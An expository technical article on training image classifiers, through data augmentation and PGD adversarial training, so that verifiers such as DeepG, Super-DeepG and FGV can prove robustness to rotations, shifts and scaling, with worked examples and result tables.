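# Combining PGD adversarial training with data augmentation to make networks verifiably robust to image transformations

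## What has to be proved, and what the two training methods are

An image classifier, today nearly always a neural network, assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "ship" or "frog". The network can change its answer when the picture turns by a few degrees or shifts by a pixel or two, although a person would see the same thing. Data augmentation trains the network on randomly turned, shifted or rescaled copies of its training pictures. Adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD) trains it on pictures to which a search procedure has added the most harmful pixel noise it can find. Balunovic, Baader and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2019) combined the two methods in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* to train networks for which a computer can prove that no rotation, shift or rescaling within a stated range changes the answer. The combination produced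 more proofs than any of the five other training methods they tried.

Engineers at Airbus and at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, want such proofs for networks that find the runway in a camera image during landing. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) name this as their aim in *Certified geometric robustness*, but their experiments so far use standard datasets of small images, and they leave runway detection to later work. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a landing system in which a first network draws a box around the runway, a second stage locates the runway's corners inside the box, and a third calculates the aircraft's position and attitude from the corners. The operating conditions allow the aircraft to roll by up to 30 degrees either way at six kilometres from the runway, and by up to 10 degrees over the last two and a half kilometres. Roll rotates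 the camera image, so the first network has to find the runway at every angle in that range.

### Classifiers and transformations

A network receives a greyscale image as a grid of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a colour image as three such grids. It computes one score per class from these numbers and predicts the class with the highest score. Most of the experiments in this field use MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Each dataset has ten classes.

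A parameterised transformation is a rule for changing a picture that has one or more adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. Software applies such a rule backwards. For each pixel of the new picture it computes the place in the original from which the content comes. With coordinates $(x, y)$ measured from the centre of the picture, the places are these:

| Transformation | Parameter | Place in the original |
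|---|---|---|
| Rotation | angle $\theta$ | $(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta,\; -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta)$ |
| Translation (shift) | distances $v_1, v_2$ | $(x - v_1,\; y - v_2)$ |
| Scaling | factor $\lambda$ | $(x/\lambda,\; y/\lambda)$ |
| Shearing (slanting) | factor $m$ | $(x - my,\; y)$ |

The point that supplies a pixel's new value usually falls between pixels of the original image, so the software uses bilinear interpolation, which blends the four nearest pixels and gives closer ones more weight. For example, under a rotation of 10 degrees, a pixel ten places to the right of the centre takes its value from the point (9.85, −1.74). If pixel centres sit at whole numbers, the pixel at (10, −2) gets about 62% of the weight and three neighbours share the rest. Contrast and brightness changes are simpler because they leave every pixel where it is. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*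 (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) replaces a pixel value $p$ with $(1+\alpha)p + \beta$, cut off at 0 and 1, where $\alpha$ is the contrast change and $\beta$ is the brightness change.

A transformation range gives an interval for each parameter, such as all angles from −10 to 10 degrees. A sequence of transformations that rescales an image, rotates it, and changes its brightness and contrast has four parameters, so its range is a four-dimensional box.

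### Attack and proof

There are infinitely many angles between −10 and 10 degrees, and each produces a different image. Testing them in steps of a thousandth of a degree takes 20,001 runs of the network on a single photograph and still leaves gaps between the tested angles. The scores can dip inside a gap, since neither the blending of pixels nor the network's output changes linearly with the angle. Two parameters require far more runs, since shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, in steps of a thousandth of a pixel, produce about 16 million images. Some earlier work allowed only a finite list of transformations, which a computer can check exhaustively. Balunovic and colleagues point out that exhaustive checking fails for a continuous range.

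An attack searches the range for parameters that make the network misclassify a picture. The group used a simple attack that tried 100 random parameter settings for each picture. If any setting causes an error, the network is not robust on that picture, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once with that setting. Finding no error does not prove that the network is robust. On one of the group's MNIST networks, the attack found no errors on any picture for a mixture of 5% scaling, 5 degrees of rotation, 5% contrast and a slight change of brightness, yet the group could prove the network robust on only 34% of the pictures. The network may also be robust on the other 66%, or there may be settings that cause errors but were missed by the 100 random draws.

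The property to prove fits in one line. Let $x$ be the original picture, $c$ its correct class, $B$ the transformation range, $g_x(\kappa)$ the picture after a transformation with parameters $\kappa$, and $f_i$ the network's score for class $i$. The network is robust on $x$ over $B$ if

$$f_c(g_x(\kappa)) > f_i(g_x(\kappa)) \quad \text{for every } \kappa \in B \text{ and every class } i \neq c.$$

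In words, the correct class scores highest at every point of the range. An equivalent form asks for the smallest lead that the correct class ever has over a rival,

$$m(x) = \min_{\kappa \in B}\; \min_{i \neq c}\; \big[ f_c(g_x(\kappa)) - f_i(g_x(\kappa)) \big],$$

and requires $m(x) > 0$. The ranges in use all contain the zero transformation, which leaves the picture as it is. A picture that the network already gets wrong in its original state therefore fails at once.

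A verifier is a program that tries to prove this property. Computing $m(x)$ exactly is impractical, so the verifier encloses all the transformed pictures in a larger but simpler set and computes a lower bound, a number below which the lead cannot fall. A bound of 0.4 proves the property, but a bound of −0.3 is inconclusive because the true smallest lead might be 0.2 or −0.1. A verifier is sound if its bound never exceeds the true value, so it never declares a picture robust when it is not. Because the bound can be lower than the true value, a sound verifier will fail on some pictures that are robust.

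The number of pictures left without a proof depends on the verification method as well as the network. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran one verifier twice on the same MNIST network, using 50 pictures and rotations of up to 10 degrees, and changed only how tightly they enclosed the transformed pictures. The verifier proved robustness for 20% of the pictures with the looser enclosure and 48% with the tighter one. A low rate of proofs can therefore result from either a fragile network or a loose enclosure.

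All these proofs are deterministic, so if the verifier is sound, they hold for every parameter in the range. Probabilistic certificates are based on running the network on many randomly altered copies of a picture. They extend to larger networks but carry a small chance of wrongly certifying a fragile picture as robust. Yang and colleagues think this may rule them out for uses such as driving.

### The two training methods

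No verifier can prove a property that the network lacks, and a network trained in the ordinary way may have very little robustness to prove. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) examined a network that judges whether a runway is visible and that was trained without regard to robustness. They could certify 16% of the test pictures against camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% against camera rotations of one degree. A landing aircraft moves its camera much more than this. Some of the shortfall may come from their enclosure rather than the network. The usual remedy is to change how the network is trained.

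Data augmentation changes only the training pictures. Each time a picture is used, the software transforms it with parameters drawn at random from a chosen range and keeps the original label. With rotation, the network therefore sees the same picture at many angles over the course of training. Balunovic and colleagues matched the augmentation to the property they wanted to certify, so they used rotated pictures to train a network whose robustness to rotation they wanted to certify. Because the angles are drawn at random, this training favors good performance at a typical angle. It gives no extra weight to the worst angle and doesn't guarantee anything about angles that were never drawn.

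PGD training also targets the worst case, but for pixel noise rather than for rotations or shifts. Each pixel may change independently of its neighbours by at most a fixed amount, the radius. Within that limit, a search follows the gradient, the direction in which changes to the pixels raise the network's error fastest, and the network then trains on the noisy picture with its correct label. The search finds very harmful noise but not necessarily the most harmful, so PGD training doesn't prove robustness either. The radius has to stay below 0.5, because at 0.5 the noise could turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A small rotation, however, can turn a black pixel at the edge of a pen stroke white, which is a change of nearly 1, so it is not obvious why PGD training should help against rotations. The ETH group tried it because of the verifier, whose enclosing set also contains pictures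 that no rotation produces and that differ from the real ones much as noisy pictures do.

### Two measures under one name

After training, the experimenters take a set of test pictures, run the attack and the verifier on each, and count. Clean accuracy is the share of untransformed test pictures that the network classifies correctly. Two further measures describe the proofs, and they differ only in what they divide by:

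$$\text{certified accuracy} = \frac{\text{pictures proved robust}}{\text{all pictures tested}}, \qquad \text{certified share} = \frac{\text{pictures proved robust}}{\text{pictures correct before transformation}}.$$

The certified accuracy is the certified share multiplied by the clean accuracy on the same pictures, so it can never exceed the clean accuracy. A picture is undecided if the attack finds no error and the verifier finds no proof of robustness.

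Papers use the word "certified" for both measures. For example, the ETH group trained a CIFAR-10 network for rotations of up to 10 degrees. Balunovic and colleagues took 100 test pictures, excluded those the network misclassified to begin with, and reported 87.8% certified. Yang and colleagues report 65.0% for the same network and verifier, as do Cohen and colleagues, who verified it again in 2026. Both figures are correct because the network classified 74 of the 100 pictures correctly and the verifier proved 65 of them robust, which gives a certified accuracy of 65% and a certified share of 65/74, or 87.8%. The attack succeeded on 8 of the 74 pictures (10.8%), and one picture remains undecided.

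The original paper makes the conversion harder than it need be, because the accuracy beside the 87.8% is 71.2%. That figure does not describe the 100 pictures in question. Anyone who multiplies the two arrives at 62.5%, a number that belongs to no experiment. The count of 74 comes from the later verification by Cohen and colleagues, and similar arithmetic recovers the counts for three more of the 2019 networks:

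| Network and transformation range | Correct, of 100 | Broken by the attack | Proved | Undecided | Certified accuracy | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 74 | 8 | 65 | 1 | 65% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 2° and shearing 2% | 72 | 4 | 39 | 29 | 39% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 79 | 3 | 43 | 33 | 43% | 54.4% |
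| MNIST, rotation 30° | 98 | 0 | 86 | 12 | 86% | 87.8% |

The 87.8% in the last row (86 of 98) makes two quite different networks look equally good, but the match is a coincidence, and their certified accuracies are 21 points apart. The two measures differ most when the network's clean accuracy is low. On MNIST, where clean accuracy is near 100%, they are almost the same, while on CIFAR-10 they differ by 11 to 23 points. For the 10-degree rotations, a better verifier could certify at most one more picture. In the two rows below, around 30 pictures are undecided, and a better verifier might certify many of them without any change to the training.

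The small sample adds uncertainty too. Each proof is exact for its own picture, but a rate of 65% measured on 100 pictures has a standard error of about 5 points. Yang and colleagues, whose verifier is fast enough for the full test set, saw this sampling effect on their own CIFAR-10 network. They certified 49% of the 100 pictures from the earlier study and 42.3% of all 10,000.

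## Describing all transformed images in a form a verifier can use

A verifier works on a set of images, so the first step is to describe every image that the transformation range can produce. When an MNIST digit rotates through a range of angles, its 784 pixel values change together, and the resulting images form a bent, kinked curve in 784-dimensional space. The usual verifiers cannot take such a curve as input, so they need a simpler set that encloses the curve, called a convex relaxation.

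### Fixing the set of pictures

The property must specify the transformation, its range, the interpolation rule and the padding (the pixel values that fill any gap at the border). For a sequence of transformations, it must also specify the order, since shifting an image and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first. Contrast and brightness changes come last, after interpolation.

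The inverse formulas given earlier lead from a pixel $(u,v)$ of the new picture to a source point $(u',v') = T_\kappa^{-1}(u,v)$ in the original, where $\kappa$ stands for the parameters. Yang and colleagues write bilinear interpolation at that point as

$$I_x(u',v') = \sum_{n}\sum_{m} x_{n,m}\,\max(0,\,1-|u'-u_m|)\,\max(0,\,1-|v'-v_n|).$$

Here $x_{n,m}$ is the value of the original pixel in row $n$ and column $m$, and $(u_m, v_n)$ is its centre. Each factor falls to zero once the pixel is one unit away from the source point, so at most four pixels contribute. The new pixel has the value $p(\kappa) = I_x(T_\kappa^{-1}(u,v))$. As the rotation angle grows, the source point moves along an arc through the original image. The new pixel's value changes smoothly while the source point stays between the same four original pixels, and it can have a kink wherever the point crosses into the area between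 a different four.

Near the border of a transformed picture, the source point can lie outside the original. Balunovic and colleagues and Yang's group fill the gap with black. For any other padding, Yang's group first adds a margin of that padding around the original, then transforms the enlarged picture and crops it back to size. A proof holds only for the padding used, and the choice affects how many pictures can be proved robust. Durand and colleagues verified a CIFAR-10 network against a camera that turns sideways by up to 2.5 degrees. They proved 34% of the pictures robust with black padding and 42% when they repeated or mirrored the picture's own border. They attribute the difference to the stark black edges, which make the pictures unlike the training data.

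### One interval per pixel

The simplest enclosure gives each pixel a lowest and a highest value. Yang's group demonstrates the calculation on one colour channel of a picture of three by three pixels, which they rescale by up to 2% either way:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.55 & 0.50 & 0.42\\ 0.53 & 0.49 & 0.51\\ 0.56 & 0.62 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top-left pixel is at $(-1, 1)$. Dividing both coordinates by a factor between 0.98 and 1.02 puts its source point between −1.02 and −0.98 horizontally and between 0.98 and 1.02 vertically. The interpolation formula gives a range for each weight: 0.96 to 1 for the pixel itself, 0 to 0.02 for the neighbour on the right, the same for the neighbour below, and at most 0.0004 for the centre pixel. Multiplying each range by the corresponding pixel's value and adding the results gives an interval from 0.53 to 0.57 for the transformed pixel.

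The true range is about 0.528 to 0.550, roughly half as wide as the one from interval arithmetic. Interval arithmetic treats the four weights as if they varied independently, so its upper end of 0.57 combines a weight of 1 on the pixel itself with weights of 0.02 on both neighbours. No scaling factor produces that combination, because the weights never add up to more than 1. The lower end is accurate, and comes from shrinking the picture by 2%, which draws in a little black from outside. If the border had been repeated outwards, the same shrinking would have left the pixel at 0.55.

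Intervals lose more precision when the network combines two pixels. Suppose a neuron subtracts the top-right pixel from the top-left one. Both pixels darken when the picture shrinks, so their difference stays between 0.125 and 0.130 for every scaling in the range. The interval for the top-right pixel is 0.40 to 0.44. Subtracting it from the top-left pixel's interval gives a difference between 0.09 and 0.17, a range about 15 times as wide as the true one. The intervals don't record that one scaling factor governs all nine pixels, so the enclosure includes pictures in which one corner has shrunk and another has grown.

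The advantage of this calculation is its speed. Yang's group used it to build the Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV), which computes the source points and weights for all pixels at once on a graphics processor (GPU). Typically, more than 99% of the weights are zero, and FGV stores only the nonzero ones. The weights depend on the transformation and the size of the picture but not on its content, so FGV calculates them once and reuses them for every picture of that size.

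### Linear constraints and DeepG

Linear constraints keep the missing link. They bound each pixel from below and above by linear functions of the transformation parameters:

$$\underline{w}^\top \kappa + \underline{b} \;\le\; p(\kappa) \;\le\; \overline{w}^\top \kappa + \overline{b} \quad \text{for every } \kappa \text{ in the range.}$$

Each pixel has its own coefficients, but all pixels share the same $\kappa$. In the small picture, with $\lambda$ now standing for the change in scale (from −0.02 to 0.02), the top-left pixel lies between $0.538 + 0.52\lambda$ and $0.55 + 0.52\lambda$, and the top-right pixel lies between $0.413 + 0.51\lambda$ and $0.42 + 0.51\lambda$. When the neuron subtracts the top-right pixel from the top-left, the $\lambda$ terms almost cancel. The difference is between 0.118 and 0.137, which is still wider than the true range but about a quarter as wide as the range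 the intervals gave.

Finding good linear constraints for a real transformation is harder, because the formula for $p(\kappa)$ chains together sines, cosines, products and kinks. Errors add up if each operation is bounded separately and the bounds are then combined. DeepG, the system that Balunovic's group built, instead treats the whole chain as a single function from parameters to pixel value. For comparison, the group also built a careful version of the operation-by-operation approach. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, that version led to proofs for 14% of the images, compared with 90% for DeepG.

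DeepG computes a lower bound in three steps, and an upper bound in the same way. It starts by drawing parameter settings $\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_N$ at random from the range and computing the pixel's value at each. It then looks for the linear function that stays below all the sampled values and comes as close to them as possible on average:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,p(\kappa_i) - (w^\top\kappa_i + b)\,\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top\kappa_i + b \le p(\kappa_i)\ \text{ for every } i.$$

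This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly.

The paper follows one pixel of an MNIST digit through the procedure. The digit turns by an angle $\varphi$ between 0 and $\pi/4$ radians (45 degrees), and five sampled angles give these values:

| Angle $\varphi$ (radians) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
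| Fitted line $1.07 - 0.9\varphi$ | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The line touches the first and last samples and runs below the other three. It is not yet a valid lower bound, because the program constrains it only at the sampled angles. At $\varphi = 0$ the line is at 1.07, above the maximum pixel value of 1, and at 45 degrees it is at 0.36, above the pixel's actual value of 0.30.

The second step bounds the largest violation, the greatest height by which the line rises above the true curve anywhere in the range. Sampling more angles cannot settle this, for the same reason that an attack cannot prove robustness. DeepG relies instead on a limit to how fast the violation can change. If the violation $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of the parameter (such an $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant), then within a cell of half-width $h$ around a point $c$ it cannot exceed

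$$f(c) + L\,h.$$

For example, if the violation is 0.03 at the centre of a cell, $L$ is 2 and the half-width is 0.05, the violation is at most 0.03 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.13 anywhere in the cell. Splitting the cell in two halves the half-width, so the added term falls from 0.10 to 0.05. DeepG repeatedly splits the cell with the highest upper limit and drops cells whose limits show that they cannot contain the largest violation. It stops when no remaining limit exceeds the largest violation found so far by more than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. DeepG obtains $L$ by applying interval arithmetic to the derivative of the violation. A loose $L$ slows the search but does not make the result invalid.

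For the example pixel, with a tolerance of 0.02, the search finds a violation of 0.08. In the third step, DeepG lowers the line by the sum of the violation and the tolerance, which gives $1.07 - 0.08 - 0.02 - 0.9\varphi = 0.97 - 0.9\varphi$. This line is below the true curve at every angle from 0 to 45 degrees, so the bound is sound. At 45 degrees, the line is at 0.26 and the pixel's value is 0.30. The lower end of an interval bound for this pixel could be at most 0.30, whereas the linear bound guarantees a value of at least 0.88 at 0.1 radians.

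Balunovic's group proved that, with enough samples, the average gap between such a bound and the curve will, with high probability, exceed the smallest gap any linear bound can achieve by at most the tolerance plus an arbitrarily small amount. Modest settings bring the bounds fairly close to this limit. In a test that combined rotations of up to 2 degrees with scaling of up to 5%, 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.1 left an average distance of 0.032 between the lower and upper bounds. A tolerance of 0.01 reduced this to 0.010. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001, the distance was still 0.005 because a straight line cannot follow a curve exactly.

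### Cutting the range into splits

Cutting the range into small pieces, called splits, and giving each its own enclosure reduces the error from curvature, because most curves are nearly straight over a short stretch. Where the curve is smooth, halving a split reduces the gap between the best linear bounds to about a quarter, while an interval bound shrinks only by half. When Durand's group widened a rotation range on MNIST from 5 to 20 degrees without splitting it, the area between the bounds grew about tenfold.

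The verifier runs once for each split. The image is proved robust only if every run succeeds, and is otherwise left undecided.

With one parameter, halving the width of the splits doubles the number of runs. Cohen and colleagues divided the range from −30 to 30 degrees into 10 splits of 6 degrees or 60 splits of one degree. With several parameters, the total is the product of the number of splits for each. Yang's group covered shifts of up to two pixels in each direction with squares of 0.05 by 0.05 pixels, which takes 80 × 80 = 6,400 splits. For a combination of shearing, rotation, scaling, contrast and brightness, they divided the first three ranges into 16, 64 and 16 parts and did not divide the last two, giving 16,384 splits. Halving every split along all five parameters would multiply that number by 32.

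Looser enclosures require finer splits of the transformation range. On a CIFAR-10 network that Yang's group had trained for FGV, Cohen's group adjusted the split sizes until FGV and their own tool, Super-DeepG, proved about the same share of images robust. FGV needed splits of 0.0002 degrees, or 100,000 for the range from −10 to 10 degrees. Super-DeepG, with linear constraints, needed splits of 0.0125 degrees, or 1,600. FGV can handle the larger number because each of its runs takes so little computation.

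### Closed formulas in place of search

DeepG solves a linear program and runs a search for every pixel of every picture in every split. Both procedures are iterative and take a different number of steps for each pixel, so they are poorly suited to a GPU, which is fast when it performs the same calculation on many numbers at once. Super-DeepG, which Cohen's group published in April 2026, keeps DeepG's three steps but replaces both procedures with fixed-length calculations.

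Super-DeepG replaces the linear program with a search based on the fact that the best line under a set of points touches at least one of them. A line that touched none could be raised slightly, bringing it closer to the points while still keeping it below them. Super-DeepG therefore tries each sample in turn as a pivot that the line must pass through. To stay below the samples to the right of the pivot, the line must have a slope no greater than the smallest slope from the pivot to any of them. The samples to the left set a lower limit on the slope in the same way. If the lower limit does not exceed the upper limit, one of the two gives the line with the smallest average gap for that pivot. Super-DeepG keeps the line with the smallest average gap across all pivots.

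For the five samples of the rotated pixel, the slopes from the first sample to the other four are −0.1, −0.2, −0.475 and −0.9, so a line through the first sample must have a slope of −0.9 or lower to stay below them. The best choice is −0.9, and the line through (0.1, 0.98) with that slope is $1.07 - 0.9\varphi$, the same one that the linear program found. The last sample leads to the same line, and no line through any of the middle three stays below all the samples. With $d$ parameters, there is a best bound that passes through $d+1$ samples, so the program checks all groups of that size. Ten samples and two parameters make 120 groups, but a thousand samples would make about 166 million. Cohen's group found no major improvement beyond ten samples, even with wide splits of 6 degrees.

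For the correction, Super-DeepG lays a fixed grid of $N$ equal cells over the split, evaluates the gap between curve and line at all the centres at once, and lowers the line accordingly. To be at least as precise as DeepG with tolerance $\varepsilon$ on a split of width $\Delta$, the grid needs

$$N \ge \frac{L\,\Delta}{2\varepsilon}$$

cells. For MNIST rotations the group used $L = 29$. A split of 6 degrees (about 0.1 radians) with a tolerance of 0.0001 then needs 14,500 cells, while a split of one degree with a tolerance of 0.001 needs 247. These cells are cheaper than splits, because they serve only to correct the bounds and never require a run of the network. On a GPU the whole procedure ran up to 526 times faster than DeepG did on an ordinary processor.

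The fixed grid has $N^d$ cells for $d$ parameters. At 250 cells per parameter, that is 62,500 cells for a two-dimensional shift and almost four billion for a combination of four transformations with one parameter each. DeepG's search avoids much of this work because it refines only the cells that matter. Cohen's group says that the same mathematics applies to sequences of transformations, but the reported experiments cover only single transformations, the largest being a two-dimensional shift.

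### Several lines per pixel

Batten and colleagues took the opposite course and made each enclosure tighter so as to need fewer splits. Their piecewise linear method bounds a pixel from below by the highest of several linear functions and from above by the lowest of several:

$$\max_{j=1,\dots,q}\{\underline{w}_j^\top\kappa + \underline{b}_j\} \;\le\; p(\kappa) \;\le\; \min_{j=1,\dots,q}\{\overline{w}_j^\top\kappa + \overline{b}_j\}.$$

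With $q = 1$, this is the enclosure that DeepG computes. The experiments use $q = 2$. Fitting both lines jointly is difficult because the program would also have to determine where one line takes over from the other. The method therefore divides the range in advance and solves a separate small linear program for each part. Each line must stay below the samples from the entire range but is fitted closely only to those in its own part. A Lipschitz search then finds the largest violation of the combined bound, and the method shifts the bound to make it sound.

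Unlike splitting, this takes only one run of the verifier for the whole range. Two lines fit best around a curve with a single sharp peak or dip. For rotation, their advantage over one line increased with the angle up to about 15 degrees, but for scaling it peaked at a magnification of 1.25 and then declined because the curves became more complicated. A bound of this form must be convex, so it cannot follow a curve that rises and falls several times. Even with unlimited lines, the tightest possible bound is the convex hull, the smallest convex set around the true values. Splitting can be tighter because each part of the range has its own, smaller hull.

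The method also requires a verifier that accepts several constraints per pixel. Batten's group used VENUS, which turns the whole problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be integers. Cohen's group points out that this approach scales poorly to large networks.

The same construction works for other transformations if there is a formula for the source point and a limit on how fast the pixel value can change. Durand's group used this to extend the piecewise linear method to three-dimensional camera movements. For these movements, the source coordinates are fractions whose denominator can reach zero, where the pixel value's rate of change would be unlimited. In their examples, this happened only at camera angles of 72 degrees or more, far outside the ranges they tested.

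### Carrying the enclosure through the network

The enclosure describes the pixels, but the property concerns the network's output scores. Most networks in these experiments alternate linear layers, which compute weighted sums of their inputs, with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Deciding exactly which scores can occur is NP-hard for such networks, as *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) notes, so the run time of every known exact method can grow very quickly with network size. VENUS attempts the exact calculation and sometimes runs out of time, while the faster tools compute bounds on the scores.

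Interval propagation, which FGV uses, carries a lowest and a highest value for each neuron from layer to layer. If the inputs of a linear layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, the outputs have midpoints $W\mu + b$ and half-widths $|W|\,r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, the program applies the function to both ends of the interval. Because $|W|$ drops the signs, half-widths add up even when one neuron's movement would cancel another's. This made the interval for the difference between the two corner pixels so wide, and the same loss of precision recurs at every layer.

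DeepPoly, the verifier that DeepG uses, and CROWN, which Super-DeepG uses, carry linear functions instead. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, describe the general scheme: the program encloses each elementary operation between linear functions that hold over that operation's range of inputs, and then combines them. The linear layers need no approximation. A ReLU needs none either if its input $z$ is certain to be positive or certain to be negative. If the input can lie anywhere between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the usual upper bound is the straight line

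$$\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},$$

and a simple lower bound is either 0 or $z$. For inputs between −1 and 2, the upper line stands at 0.67 when $z = 0$, although the true output is 0. Every neuron whose input can take either sign adds a gap of this kind.

To test a rival class, CROWN computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead, $f_c - f_i$, by working backwards through the network. It writes the lead as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer, then replaces each neuron with its lower bound if its weight is positive and its upper bound if its weight is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only pixels remain. Super-DeepG adds the transformation as an extra first layer, so a final substitution replaces the pixels with their linear constraints. This leaves a single linear function $a^\top\kappa + d$ of the angle, shift or scale. Its smallest value over a split lies at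 one of the corners, so it is easy to compute. If that value is positive for every rival class, the network is robust on that split.

With interval bounds on the pixels, the last substitution would replace each pixel with a constant, and changes shared between pixels could no longer cancel. The linear constraints help only if the verifier keeps them in linear form as it propagates them through the network.

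### Slack as pixel noise

Linear constraints still leave slack between the lower and upper bounds. In the three by three picture, once the scaling factor is fixed, the top-left pixel can still vary within a band 0.012 wide and the top-right pixel within a band 0.007 wide. For each parameter setting, the enclosure therefore contains the correctly transformed picture and every version of it that can be made by changing pixels independently within these bands. PGD training uses the same kind of small changes, but with one radius for the whole picture, while the slack is wide for some pixels and close to zero for others.

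The intervals are also comparable in width to the noise ranges used in PGD training. Yang's group measured an average interval width of 0.010 in their own enclosures for MNIST rotations in splits of 0.25 degrees, and the widest interval in each image averaged 0.124. For shifts in squares of 0.05 pixels, these widths were 0.022 and 0.181. A common noise radius for PGD training on MNIST is 0.1, which lets each pixel vary within an interval 0.2 wide.

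Balunovic's group tried PGD training because the slack resembles noise. A network trained only on transformed images has not been trained on the noisy versions that fill the rest of the enclosure, and misclassifying even one of them prevents the proof. If the network instead classifies every transformed image correctly under noise as large as the slack around it, then it is correct on the entire enclosure, although the verifier may still fail to prove this because it approximates the network's computations.

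## Training on randomly transformed images

*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) notes that augmentation changes only the distribution of the data, not the design of the network. It gives the example of rotating a collection of upright rectangles, which produces rectangles at every angle.

### The procedure and what it minimises

Training with augmentation repeats these steps:

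1. Take a batch of training pictures with their correct classes.
2. For each picture $x$, draw parameters $\kappa$ at random from the training range, usually with equal probability everywhere.
3. Compute the transformed picture $g_x(\kappa)$ and keep the original class $c$ as its label.
4. Compute the loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the network's scores favour wrong classes, and average it over the batch.
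5. Change the network's weights by a small step in the direction that lowers this average.

Some programs draw one set of parameters for the whole batch. Yang and colleagues do this in their own training method, so the software calculates the interpolation weights only once per batch. The long-run average stays the same, but individual steps are noisier because every image in the batch is transformed in the same way.

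Over many batches, the procedure looks for a network $f$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\kappa \sim U(B)}\big[\,\ell(f(g_x(\kappa)),\,c)\,\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average and $U(B)$ for a uniform draw from the range $B$. A proof concerns the worst parameters in the range, so the matching objective would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\;\max_{\kappa \in B}\;\ell(f(g_x(\kappa)),\,c).$$

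The maximum is never below the average, so a network with a low worst-case loss also has a low average loss, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose a network misclassifies a digit only in a 0.6-degree window of rotation angles between −30 and 30 degrees. At a random angle in that range it is right 99% of the time, but no sound verifier can prove it robust on that digit.

Training may never sample from such a window. Yang's group trained their MNIST networks for 100 passes through the data, so each digit appeared at 100 random angles. About 37% of windows this size would contain none of those angles. For a mixture of five transformations, 100 draws cover the range about as densely as a grid with two or three values per parameter. Other digits of the same class fill some of the gaps, since what the network learns from one picture carries over to similar ones.

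### Augmented networks under attack

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared networks' accuracy under random and worst-case transformations. They combined rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width in each direction, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their strongest attack tried all 775 combinations on a grid of 31 angles and five shifts along each axis. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that each network classified correctly after one random transformation and after the worst one on the grid. "Wider range" means training on rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to about 13%.

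| Training | MNIST, random | MNIST, grid | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 26.0 | 60.9 | 2.8 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| Augmentation, same range | 99.4 | 95.8 | 90.9 | 58.9 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| Augmentation, wider range | 99.3 | 97.0 | 91.2 | 61.7 | 67.6 | 33.9 |
| Worst-of-10, same range | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 | 73.2 | 52.8 |
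| Worst-of-10, wider range | 99.4 | 97.9 | 92.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 | 50.2 |

The paper's abstract describes the robustness from augmentation as relatively small. That is accurate for ImageNet, where augmentation added 1.5 points against the grid, but it understates the rise from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still 32 points lower under the worst transformation than under a random one. The grid also has gaps of 2 degrees and, on the small pictures, 1.5 pixels, so the true worst-case accuracy can be no higher than measured. A sound verifier therefore could not certify more than 58.9% of these test pictures for that network and range, however tight its enclosures.

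Rotating or shifting an image pushes part of it out of the frame, which might explain the errors. Engstrom's group tested this by placing the images on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was lost. The augmented CIFAR-10 network then reached 63.6% accuracy against the grid, only a little better than before.

On ImageNet, augmentation also lowered accuracy on untransformed pictures from 76.0% to 66.0%. This was below the same network's 68.6% accuracy on randomly transformed pictures. Transformations drawn uniformly at random seldom leave a picture nearly upright and centred, so the network saw few such pictures during training.

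### Worst-of-k training and voting

The last two rows of the table come from a procedure between the two objectives. Worst-of-$k$ training draws $k$ sets of parameters for each picture, runs the network on all $k$ versions and takes the gradient step only on the version with the highest loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\kappa_1,\dots,\kappa_k \sim U(B)}\Big[\max_{i=1,\dots,k}\;\ell(f(g_x(\kappa_i)),\,c)\Big].$$

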